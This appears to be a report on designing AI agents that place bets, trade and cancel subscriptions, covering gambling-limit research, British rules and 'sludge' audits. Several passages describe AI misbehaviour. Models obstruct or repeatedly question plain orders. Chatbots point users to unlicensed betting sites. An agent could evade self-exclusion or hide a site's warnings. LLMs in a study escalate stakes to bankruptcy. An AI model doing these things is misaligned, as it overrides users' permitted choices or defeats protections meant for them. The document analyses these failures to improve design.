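A user can at least test a rule like "Buy $100 after a 2% fall" against past prices. She can't do that with "Look for opportunities while I sleep", because it leaves the agent to decide what counts as an opportunity. Before acting on an instruction that open, the agent should propose which assets it will trade, how much it will put into each and when it will stop. She can leave those decisions to the agent if she prefers, but she should start with a small balance.

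## Placing bets

A £500 bet on a match is won or lost within about two hours. The user can't wait overnight to decide, as he can with a resignation letter, or sell early to recover some of his money, as with an option, so most of the protection has to be in place before he thinks of the bet. Gambling sites have long let customers set limits, take breaks and ban themselves, and researchers have tested several of these tools on real accounts.

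### Limits that customers choose

A deposit limit caps how much a customer can pay into a gambling account in a day, week or month. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) tested whether prompting new customers to set a limit reduces their losses. Paf, a publicly governed gambling company in Finland's Åland Islands, randomly assigned new customers to see a prompt at one of three moments or not at all. The researchers followed 4,328 of them who mainly played slots for 90 days.

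| Prompt | Set a limit | Later raised or removed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 40.6% of those who set one |
| During registration | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 29.2% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 39.0% |

Prompted customers set many more limits but lost about as much as the others. This was also true among the most active tenth of customers. Among customers who lost money, the estimated effect of a prompt ranged from about a 20% reduction in losses to a 7% increase, so the trial makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't exclude a modest one.

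Half of these customers gambled on three days or fewer, so many had little to limit. Those who spent heavily could set their limit at any amount. Paf applied decreases immediately and increases after seven days, but its message to customers who reached their limit included the words "Click here to change the limit."

In Australia, few bettors set limits after receiving messages about them. Heirene and Gainsbury's *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* studied 26,560 regular bettors on four sites where customers had already been required to set a limit or opt out. Of those who received messages, 0.71% set a limit within five days, compared with 0.08% of those who received none. Neither the wording nor whether the message came by email or as a notice in the account made a clear difference. Even if setting a limit halved a customer's spending, the messages would cut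 total spending by only about 0.3%.

Far more people set a betting limit when they are made to choose whether to have one. When Australia began requiring online gamblers to set a limit or opt out, the number setting one on a single site rose from 4 a month to 187, according to the University of Sydney's *Voluntary betting controls are a bad gamble* (2021). An agent should ask about a betting limit when the user first connects a gambling account, rather than leave the option in a settings menu.

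### Why limit-setters differ

Comparing people who set limits with people who don't gives contradictory results, even within the Paf trial. The trial's comparisons don't show the effect of the limit itself, because the groups may have differed in other ways. Customers who set a limit and kept it without seeing a prompt lost more than unprompted customers who set none, perhaps because they already knew they had trouble stopping. But among customers who saw a prompt before their first deposit, those who set and kept a limit lost less, perhaps because they had never meant to spend much.

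Among the Australian bettors who had been spending low or moderate amounts, those who set limits later reduced their stakes and losses more than a comparison group did. *The effects of voluntary deposit limit-setting on long-term online gambling expenditure* (Griffiths, Auer and Hopfgartner, 2020) found that the heaviest gamblers who set limits also spent less a year later. Both results are encouraging, but people who set limits have often just decided to cut down and might have done so anyway. These bettors could also have moved to another site.

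CQU's *Setting limits makes a difference, but gamblers need more prompts to opt-in* reports that 45.6% of people with more serious gambling problems set at least one limit. But Gambling Research Australia found that many higher-risk gamblers don't want to limit their gambling.

### A menu that goes up to £100,000

British gambling sites used to offer deposit limits in drop-down menus that could run from £5 to hundreds of thousands of pounds. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization, suspected that the large numbers led people to choose higher limits. In spring 2020 it invited 45,000 bet365 customers to set a limit, and 4% did. Each saw either the usual menu, a menu with lower amounts or an empty box.

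Customers chose limits 45% lower with the shorter menu of lower amounts, and 46% lower with the box, than with the usual menu. Over the next 30 days, they deposited an average of £446 with the usual menu, £426 with the shorter menu and £361 with the box. The differences in deposits weren't statistically significant, but only 1,731 people set limits, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

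In a second trial, the Behavioural Insights Team added steps that asked customers to commit themselves to their limit. The limits were lower on average, but significantly fewer people set one, and deposits didn't change. The extra reading and choices may have put people off. An agent should make setting a limit as easy as placing a bet, by asking one question ("What is the most you want to deposit each month?") and not suggesting a figure.

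### Limits that nobody can decline

Compulsory limits don't depend on customers choosing to set them. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company, introduced a monthly loss limit for all its customers. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports a survey of 2,352 of them. Four-fifths approved of the limit, and very few said they gambled with other operators after reaching theirs. The paper also cites a review by Delfabbro and King, who thought Norway's experience suggested that compulsory schemes might be the only effective way to reduce harm from excessive gambling. But the survey may have missed customers who had left the company, and people don't always admit to using other sites.

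The results in Sweden were less favorable. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government imposed a weekly deposit limit that applied at each operator separately. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* surveyed heavy gamblers who had reached the limit at one operator and found that many then gambled at others. Many also thought the limit had helped them. Few reported negative effects, though these were much more common among people at risk of gambling problems.

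The two countries probably differ because Norsk Tipping has a legal monopoly on most gambling in Norway, while a Swedish gambler could open an account with another licensed company in minutes. Limits can also be too high to affect many people. The betting company bwin capped every customer's deposits, but only 160 of about 47,000 customers ever exceeded the caps, according to *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008).

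### Breaks, bans and messages

A time-out blocks an account for a short period, up to six weeks in Britain, while self-exclusion usually lasts at least six months. Riley, Oakes and Lawn reviewed 55 studies of these and other tools in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (2024). In one randomized trial, a seven-day block on gambling sites reduced at-risk gamblers' cravings but not their gambling in the short term.

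Longer bans have more support. The review describes studies in which people who excluded themselves had fewer gambling problems six months later, or spent less time and money on poker in the year after the ban ended. But heavy players who had chosen bans of less than three months spent as much as similar players who hadn't excluded themselves. In one program covering many venues, about a third of people still gambled at a venue that was supposed to turn them away.

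Direct advice can lead more people to exclude themselves from gambling or set a limit. When a Swedish state-owned operator telephoned at-risk customers, 11% excluded themselves in the following weeks and 10% set a limit, compared with 8% and 5% of a control group, according to *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*.

Warnings have less effect. In a randomized experiment, Newall and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that "When the fun stops, stop", a slogan from the British gambling industry, reduced betting. A message about the player's own behavior may work slightly better. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a pop-up that online slot players saw after 1,000 spins. More players stopped when the pop-up included a comparison with other players, but very few sessions lasted that long.

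The effect of slowing the games down is harder to judge, because Riley and colleagues found only one study of the speed of play and four of forced breaks that met their criteria.

### British rules in November 2026

Britain caps stakes on online slots but not on sports bets, so a £500 bet on a match would not break a stake limit. Other rules depend on how much the customer deposits.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires |
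|---|---|---|
| Slot stakes | Every spin | No more than £5, or £2 for customers aged 18 to 24 |
| Deposit limits | Every customer | The site must offer a limit on gross deposits, as prominently as its other financial limits |
| Financial vulnerability check | More than £150 in net deposits in 30 days | The site checks public data, such as bankruptcy records |
| Financial risk assessment, first stage | More than £5,000 in net deposits in 24 hours (£2,500 for under-25s) | The largest operators obtain data from a credit reference agency |
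| Financial risk assessment, final stage | More than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days (£750 or £2,000 for under-25s) | Operators obtain the same data at lower levels of spending |

The rule on gross deposits took effect on September 30, after the regulator postponed it by three months, according to Wiggin. A gross limit counts deposits without subtracting withdrawals. Someone who deposits £200, withdraws £150 and then redeposits the £150 has used £350 of a gross limit but only £200 of a net one. Neither limit caps losses exactly, since a customer who deposits £100 and wins £900 can still lose £1,000.

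The Gambling Commission confirmed the risk assessments in July in *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026), but has not set a start date. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* that the Commission has named the groups working on the details and will confirm the first stage's timetable at the end of the year.

*Financial risk assessments update*, written by Rhodes (2026) for the Commission, explains that an assessment gives the operator an overall result and information on defaults, arrears and debt management plans. The operator then decides whether to help the customer, for example by sending less marketing or encouraging a deposit limit. The assessment doesn't cap spending or look at income. The Commission expects fewer than 3% of accounts to need one. In the pilot, 97% of assessments needed no documents from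 the customer. At that rate, customers would have to provide documents for fewer than one account in 1,000.

The case for the checks is that high-spending customers are two to five times as likely as other consumers to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. But the data identify only people already in financial trouble, so a gambler steadily losing his savings could pass.

### Do checks push people to unlicensed sites?

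The gambling industry argues that customers who dislike the checks will move to unlicensed sites, where they have no protection. In a YouGov survey for the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, two-thirds of respondents said they would refuse to hand over financial documents. In Racing Post's *The evidence has spoken and it's time to listen*, the council's chief executive says that credit agencies can give different results for the same customer, and that anyone they flag may face questions and restrictions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of Financial Risk Assessments* (2026) also describes a pilot with unresolved issues.

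Rhodes replies that when agencies differ, one has most likely underestimated a problem or recorded it at a different time. She also argues that many operators already demand documents, and that replacing those requests with an automatic check should send fewer people to illegal sites.

Evidence from other countries shows that some people gamble elsewhere. Besides the Swedish gamblers, Riley and colleagues describe people banned from Swiss casinos who went to casinos across the border. The Norwegian survey suggests that this needn't be common. All three cases involved a limit or a ban, though, whereas a British assessment usually leaves the customer free to bet. The YouGov survey asked people to predict how they would respond to a request for documents that few customers should have to provide. The objection is therefore plausible for customers who face repeated questions or restrictions,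 but much weaker for those who never notice the check.

AI has made unlicensed sites easier to find. For Racing Post's *How ChatGPT and AI chatbots help punters to bypass affordability checks*, journalists asked six chatbots in 2026, "Where can I bet with no affordability checks". ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI gave advice, and the first three recommended particular sites. Claude and Perplexity refused. One question to each chatbot doesn't show how often it would give such advice. The journalists also tried the sites. They opened one account in a champion jockey's name, with the Gambling Commission's office as the address, and placed a £25 bet without an identity check.

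The chatbots only told the journalists where to bet. An agent with a browser and a payment card could open the account and place the bet itself. It should use only bookmakers licensed where the user lives, and it can look up British ones in the Gambling Commission's public register.

### When the model chooses the stake

An agent may also bet badly on its own. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine, starting with $100. Each spin had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the average spin lost 10% of the bet. The models could stop at any time.

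When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in 0–3.1% of games, depending on the model. When they could choose any stake from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5–72%. After a single loss, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by an average of 58% when they chose the stake, compared with 10% under fixed betting, where the share rises only because less money is left.

The researchers then gave one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, more freedom in stages:

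- With a fixed $70 stake, it went bankrupt in 2% of games.
- When it chose a stake once and had to keep it, the figure was 5%.
- When it could choose again before every spin, the figure was 85%.

Part of that jump came from the model playing longer. It usually stopped at its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake.

In a separate investment game, asking models to set their own profit target also raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models raised their target during play in nearly half of those games.

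Lee and colleagues don't claim that the models crave anything, and the models they tested are older or smaller than those in current agents, which may do better. But the experiments are a good reason not to let an agent decide how to recover a loss. An agent told to "Turn this £100 into £500 by tonight" has a target and can choose its own stakes, while "Put £10 on Saturday's match" sets the stake and no target.

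### Refusing to bet, or betting within limits

An agent could refuse all gambling, as OpenAI trained its 2025 agent to do. This rule is simple and doesn't require the agent to guess who has a gambling problem. Users who then place bets themselves will see the site's own limits and messages. But the agent would also turn away someone who bets £5 on a match every Saturday, and the rule doesn't cap what that person spends across several sites.

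The best rule depends on the kind of gambling. People accept an average loss on slots partly because they enjoy playing, and a user who isn't watching gets no enjoyment. Users would therefore give up little if agents refused to play slots or casino games unattended. An agent could also stake £7,200 an hour on slots by betting £5 a spin every 2.5 seconds, the fastest that British rules allow. When a user wants to bet on a match he plans to watch, the agent only saves him some typing, so it can reasonably place the bet if the bookmaker's terms allow it.

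The agent should place bets within a monthly limit that the user sets when he connects his account. As with other limits meant to curb impulses, a cut should apply at once, but an increase should apply only after a delay, and only if he confirms it when the delay ends. If he has a £100 limit and asks for £600 at 9 p.m. on Friday, the agent should keep to £100 that night. There will be another match to bet on next week, so waiting usually does him little harm.

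British gambling sites have to wait at least 24 hours before raising a customer's deposit limit. In a trial at the gambling company Paf, the wait was seven days, and about a third of the customers who set limits still raised or removed them. The trial didn't compare different delays. A day is a reasonable minimum for an agent asked to raise a limit, and the provider can let users choose a longer delay.

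### One limit for every bookmaker

A user with a £200 monthly limit at each of three bookmakers can deposit £600 a month. An agent makes this easier because it can move to the next site as soon as one declines a payment. Preventing this requires tracking the total in one place, such as the wallet or card used to pay all three.

The wallet would recognize payments to gambling companies by their card-network category code, add up the gross deposits, and decline any deposit that would take the total above £200. Riley and colleagues describe interviews with gamblers who could set this kind of budget across every site they used. Most didn't think their gambling was harmful, but they saw the tool as a first line of defense and said it helped them plan. As with a prepaid card, the agent must have no other way to pay, including cryptocurrency. The wallet would also hold a record of the user's gambling,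 which the provider shouldn't use for marketing.

Self-exclusion needs a firmer rule. In Britain, one registration with GAMSTOP, a national scheme, blocks a person from every licensed gambling site. An agent trying to finish a task may treat a site's refusal like any other obstacle and search for a site outside the scheme or use a partner's account. If a site turns the user away because he has excluded himself, the agent should stop trying to place the bet anywhere and tell him why.

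A gambling site may interrupt after an hour to show how long the customer has been playing, but an agent can dismiss the reminder before the customer sees it. The agent should instead pass the facts on to the customer: "You've staked £180 since 7 p.m. and you're £65 down." It should also count its bets and the money spent, because a time limit designed for a person offers little protection when software can place dozens of bets in a minute.

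### The £500 bet

At 2:20 p.m. on Saturday, November 28, Callum tells his agent, "Put £500 on Ashby Rovers to win." The match starts at 3. He usually stakes £5 and chose not to set a limit. His licensed bookmaker offers odds of 2.50, so a winning bet would return £1,250, including his stake.

The agent can estimate the bet's average cost. Suppose the odds are 3.30 for a draw and 2.80 for a defeat. Dividing 1 by each of the three odds and adding the results gives about 1.06, and the amount above 1 reflects the bookmaker's margin. If the margin is spread evenly, Rovers have about a 38% chance of winning, and a £500 bet loses an average of £28. Callum may consider £28 a fair price for an exciting afternoon, but he will either win £750 or lose £500, and losing is more likely.

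The agent shows him one question:

> Bet £500 on Ashby Rovers to win, at 2.50?
>
> If they win, you get back £1,250. If they draw or lose, you lose the £500.
>
> Your usual stake is £5.
>
> [Bet £500] [Change the stake] [Don't bet]

The last line would let Callum catch a typing mistake, and it gives him a reason to reconsider without a lecture. If he presses "Bet £500," the agent should place the bet. If the odds fall first, the agent should show him the new return and ask again.

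Callum's £500 deposit is above the £150 threshold for a vulnerability check but far below the threshold for a financial risk assessment. If the bookmaker asks about his finances, he should answer the questions himself.

If Callum had set a £100 monthly limit, the agent would tell him the bet exceeds it and stop there. It shouldn't suggest raising the limit or splitting the bet between bookmakers.

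If a user has just lost £400 on the lunchtime match and says he wants to win it back, a quick "yes" when the agent asks him to confirm a new bet is weaker evidence that he has thought about it. The agent could fill in the bet and let him submit it himself. This takes a calm bettor a few seconds, and it keeps the agent from placing one bet after another for a user who is chasing his losses.

If Callum had excluded himself from gambling in September, the agent should refuse, however clearly he repeats the order, as William Hill should have refused Graham Calvert's telephone bets. The agent can offer him the number of a gambling helpline, but it shouldn't ask why he wants to bet.

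## Telling protection from obstruction

An agent that questions Callum's £500 bet may catch a typing error or a rash decision. Questioning his usual £5 bet every Saturday would protect him from almost nothing, and he might miss the kickoff. Behavioral scientists call this kind of friction "sludge", and their work on forms, queues and subscriptions helps distinguish it from protection.

### What counts as sludge

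Richard Thaler, the economist who wrote *Nudge* with Cass Sunstein, distinguished nudges from sludge in a 2018 editorial, *Nudge, not sludge*. A nudge helps people make better choices "as judged by themselves" and leaves every option open, as a navigation app does when it suggests a route. Sludge makes wise choices harder. According to Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, Thaler gives it two defining characteristics: "Friction and bad intentions."

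Sunstein defines sludge as friction that separates people from what they want, such as a long wait on hold, regardless of the intentions behind it. Newall (2022) points out in *What is sludge?* that under this definition some sludge is good for people because it stops an impulsive act, which complicates the advice to get rid of it. Newall would count as sludge anything that leaves people worse off by their own judgment, even if it slows nobody down. His examples include gambling sites' deposit-limit menus with options up to £100,000.

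Friction can be called sludge when it keeps people from something they want or are entitled to, often to the provider's benefit. This definition is more useful to an agent than one based on bad intentions, because a safety team that adds a third "Are you sure?" means well but can still keep users from doing what they want. A question that stops an order the user would have regretted is not sludge, even if it annoys them.

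An organization can find sludge with a sludge audit. It lists the steps people must complete, measures how long each one takes and how many people give up, and checks what each step achieves. It then removes any step whose burden outweighs its benefit, or replaces it with a lighter one. In *Sludge and Ordeals*, Sunstein lists several reasons for keeping friction, such as protecting privacy, but thinks most of these defenses are much stronger in principle than in practice.

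An audit has to measure what people do, because they misjudge how easily friction stops them. In an experiment Tasoff and Letzler published in 2014, people thought there was about an 80% chance that they would mail in a form to claim money, but only 31% did. Reminders made no difference. Removing a page that people had to print and sign raised the share to about 54%.

### Canceling a subscription

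Subscriptions are the clearest case of sludge because the seller profits when a customer gives up on cancelling. Many use negative option billing, in which the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to pay (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). The customer usually needs little protection, since someone who cancels a streaming service by mistake can rejoin the same evening.

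In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that customers could join Prime with one or two clicks but had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad" internally. In September 2025 the company agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to let customers cancel by the same method they had used to join.

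The FTC had meanwhile tried to set a general standard with its "click to cancel" rule of October 2024, which would have required sellers to disclose the main terms before billing, get separate consent to recurring charges, and make canceling at least as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025 on procedural grounds, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis, according to AGG's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026* (2026). The decision brought back a 1973 rule that covers only plans, such as book clubs, that send the next item unless the member declines it, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*.

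The Amazon settlement came two months after that decision, so the FTC can act against a bad cancellation process without the rule. It relies on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026) notes has been the center of its recent enforcement. But a general rule would tell sellers in advance what they have to do.

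In March 2026 the FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking with a request for comments, which proposed no text and asked whether a new rule is necessary, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) quotes the FTC's consumer protection director as saying that negative option subscriptions can lower transaction costs and keep a service running without interruption. That is a good argument for automatic renewal, since few people want their insurance to lapse because they missed an email, but it doesn't justify making cancellation difficult.

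States and cities have adopted their own rules. Mondaq's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) reports that about 30 states have such laws. Since October 1, New York City has required that canceling be as simple as joining. Its rule bars businesses from hiding the instructions, hanging up on customers or unreasonably delaying their requests.

The European Commission presented its draft Digital Fairness Act, which isn't law yet, on November 11. Libnanews' *Entrapped subscriptions* (2026) reports that the draft would require an easy way to end contracts online and a reminder before a free trial turns into a paid plan. The cancellation option differs from the withdrawal button, which undoes a recent purchase instead of ending a continuing contract.

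An agent can spare its user most of this by clicking through the cancellation pages itself. If a page offers half price for three months, the agent should mention the offer only if the user has said the price was the problem. It should be just as quick when the user asks it to cancel the plan that pays for the agent.

### Six tests for an agent's friction

These tests apply only to friction that the user didn't choose. A gambler who has excluded himself from betting wants his agent to keep refusing to place bets, so repeating the order shouldn't end the block.

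| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does it address a stated risk? | "Leaving this phone contract before December 3 costs £90." | "For your protection, this request needs extra review." |
| Does the user learn something? | "You already have a ticket for this concert." | "Think carefully before you spend money." |
| Does it end after one clear answer? | The user says yes to the fare, and the agent books it. | The agent asks again in other words, then suggests waiting until tomorrow. |
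| Is there another route? | The agent won't submit a trade, but it fills in the order for the user to place. | The agent reports "a problem" and leaves the user to guess that it has refused. |
| Is it as strong for choices that profit the provider as for those that cost it? | The agent asks one question before buying its provider's $240 annual plan and one before canceling it. | The user can upgrade with one tap but has to answer three questions to downgrade. |
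| Does it change choices that users would regret? | In a randomized trial, users who saw the question regretted fewer orders. | The provider counts every abandoned order as a mistake prevented. |

A provider can pass the first test too easily because almost any action carries some risk. The risk should therefore be specific to the order, such as "You have never paid this account before", which gives the user something to check. "Online payments can be fraudulent" is too general because it is true of every purchase.

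Comparing profitable and costly choices works only if the stakes are similar. An agent has good reason to ask more questions before someone deletes an account with ten years of photos than before they open a new one. But when the two choices involve the same amount of money and are equally easy to reverse, it is hard to find an innocent reason for asking three questions about one and none about the other.

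A new check can't have evidence behind it on its first day. A provider can still introduce one if it passes the other tests, but should set a date to measure its effect. Otherwise the check will probably stay indefinitely, because users who give up seldom complain.

### A model that "fights" its user

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, complained about this kind of friction when the company presented its second-quarter results in July 2026. An analyst asked what Robinhood was learning from customers who traded through AI agents, and how their investments were doing. Tenev gave no investment results but described two obstacles (Robinhood, 2026). Connecting a program such as Claude Code or Codex took considerable technical skill, and the models weren't used to trading, so "sometimes they'll fight you" and customers had to work hard to get them to trade. He said Robinhood was addressing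 both.

Tenev gave no example. The models may have been wrongly declining plain orders for $200 of stock, or they may have been asking which strike price the customer wanted, as a good broker would.

Several things could justify a model's resistance to a trade:

- The order leaves out something that affects the risk, such as an option's strike price.
- The instruction came from a web page or a forwarded message, and the customer may not have seen it.
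- The customer has said something that conflicts with the order, such as that the money is for next month's rent.
- The model's developer doesn't allow it to trade, as Anthropic's rules for some of its products say. The model should then say so at the start, so that the customer can use something else.

Suppose a customer puts $1,000 into a Robinhood agent account, connects an agent to trade with it, and types "Buy $200 of Ford stock." If the model declines without naming a risk, he learns nothing new. If he has to rephrase the order three times, the model has also failed to act on one clear answer. The model has obstructed him, though the harm is small because he can still buy the stock by hand in the app.

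A model that resists at first but gives in to pressure also protects the wrong people. Someone trying to win back the day's losses may well keep pushing until the model trades, while a careful saver gives up after the first refusal. A firm rule would be better, even a strict one, because users couldn't get around it by persisting.

Robinhood earns money when customers trade, so it benefits if models hesitate less. But model developers usually earn nothing from a trade and risk bad publicity if a customer loses his savings, so they have a reason to be overcautious. A model that resisted a $200 trade but bought its developer's $200 plan without question would reveal that bias.

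The fix should remove the reluctance but keep the useful questions, which Robinhood might lose if it simply told models never to hesitate. A more precise instruction would be "If the order names the investment, the amount and any price limit, show it once for approval and then place it. If something is missing, ask for it." Customers who have turned approvals off would skip the approval step.

### Who pays for a needless question

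Answering an agent's question takes a few seconds if the user is looking at the screen. But a nurse who uses a ten-minute break to ask her agent to book a train may be back on the ward when the question arrives, and not see it until six hours later, when the cheap seats have gone. People who control their own time lose much less from the same question.

Repeated questions can burden people with unusual but settled preferences. Suppose a woman gives a third of her salary to charity every month. An agent that compares her with the average customer, rather than with her own past behavior, could question the payment each time, although she made the decision long ago. She should be able to tell it to stop asking about payments to this charity up to this amount.

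For disabled users, the answer is more complicated than removing friction. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, followed eight blind people for three weeks as they used an agent on their own Windows computers. All eight relied on screen readers, which speak the contents of the screen or send them to a braille display. The participants gave the agent 1,258 commands in 12 applications. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them. Newer models may do better.

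Some of the failures would be easy to miss without seeing the screen. Agents told to change the font to Arial and the size to 14 sometimes changed only the font. An agent asked to save a document as a PDF chose the right format but never pressed the final "Save" button. A screen-reader user has to check for errors that a sighted user might notice at a glance.

The participants wanted the agent to ask before steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting content or changing settings. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." They also wanted other kinds of help, such as an explanation of what was on the screen, what had just changed, or how to do the task themselves next time. Some avoided using the agent for banking and passwords altogether.

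This small study didn't measure how long confirmations took or how many of them people would tolerate, but it does show that a provider shouldn't remove every question for the sake of accessibility. The provider should make the questions quick to hear, with the action and the amount in the first few words, and let the user ask for more detail.

Some techniques that help sighted users may not help people who use screen readers. An animated warning does nothing for someone who hears the text, and a 30-second "Undo" button may disappear before a screen reader reaches it. The test of whether the user has another route also gives a different result for these users. "You can always do it by hand" is a fair reply to someone who can finish the job in a minute, but not to someone who turned to the agent because the website barely works with a screen reader.

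### An audit of 1,000 instructions

Suppose a provider's agent asks "Do you want to go ahead?" before 1,000 purchases. Without the question, users would have regretted 30 of them. The question stops 10 of those 30, but it also leads 20 people to abandon purchases they would not have regretted. The 970 users who would have had no regrets spend an average of 40 seconds each on the question, about 10.8 hours in all.

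The provider's own records contain only part of this:

| Figure | How the provider can learn it |
|---|---|
| 30 purchases canceled at the question | From its records |
| 40 seconds per answer | From its records, though they can't separate reading from time away from the phone |
| 10 of the cancellations prevented regret, and 20 stopped purchases that people wanted | By asking the people who canceled |
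| 20 regretted purchases went through | By asking a sample of the people who went ahead |
| What each mistake or lost purchase cost | Partly from refunds and prices, but mostly by asking |

A provider that looked only at its records might report that the question had prevented 30 mistakes, when it had prevented 10. The follow-up should also check whether any of the other 20 people bought the item by hand that evening, since those who did lost only a little time.

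The 10.8 hours are the easiest loss to measure, but not the largest. At $20 an hour, they are worth about $216. If each regretted purchase would have lost its buyer $300, stopping 10 of them saves $3,000, or $2,784 after subtracting the value of the time. Divided among the 20 abandoned purchases, that is about $139 each. The question does more harm than good if those purchases were worth, on average, more than $139 above their price to the people who gave them up.

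The averages can also hide a much greater burden on one group. If 950 of the 970 users needed 36 seconds and the other 20, who use screen readers, needed four minutes, the average would still be about 40 seconds. The provider should therefore compare times and cancellations across groups, using information that users have agreed to share.

Surveys alone can't show what people would have done without the question. To find out, the provider needs to run a trial that randomly omits the question from some purchases. It should limit the trial to purchases where the user could afford a mistake, and keep any check that catches the agent's own errors.

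In this example, users would regret 3% of purchases without the question and 2% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the provider would need answers about roughly 3,800 purchases in each group. An audit of 1,000 can find obvious sludge, such as a question whose answers never change what the agent does, but it is too small to show that the question reduces regret.

The trial should count lost purchases as well as regretted ones. The question reduces the number of people who regret buying from 30 to 20, but another 20 miss something they wanted, so the total with the wrong result rises from 30 to 40. A provider that counted only regretted purchases would see just the improvement. The question can still be worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents are much more expensive than the lost purchases.

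Before the trial starts, the provider should write down what would make it remove the question. It should remove the question if regretted purchases don't fall by a detectable amount, or if the savings are smaller than the combined value of the lost purchases and the time spent answering. If the result is close, the provider can try asking only about purchases that are unusual for the user before removing the question entirely.

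The provider should run the same audit on the question its agent asks when someone cancels the provider's own plan. Suppose that 30 in 1,000 customers change their minds when asked, and 20 of those 30 cancel a month later. The main effect of the question on those 20 was that they paid for another month.
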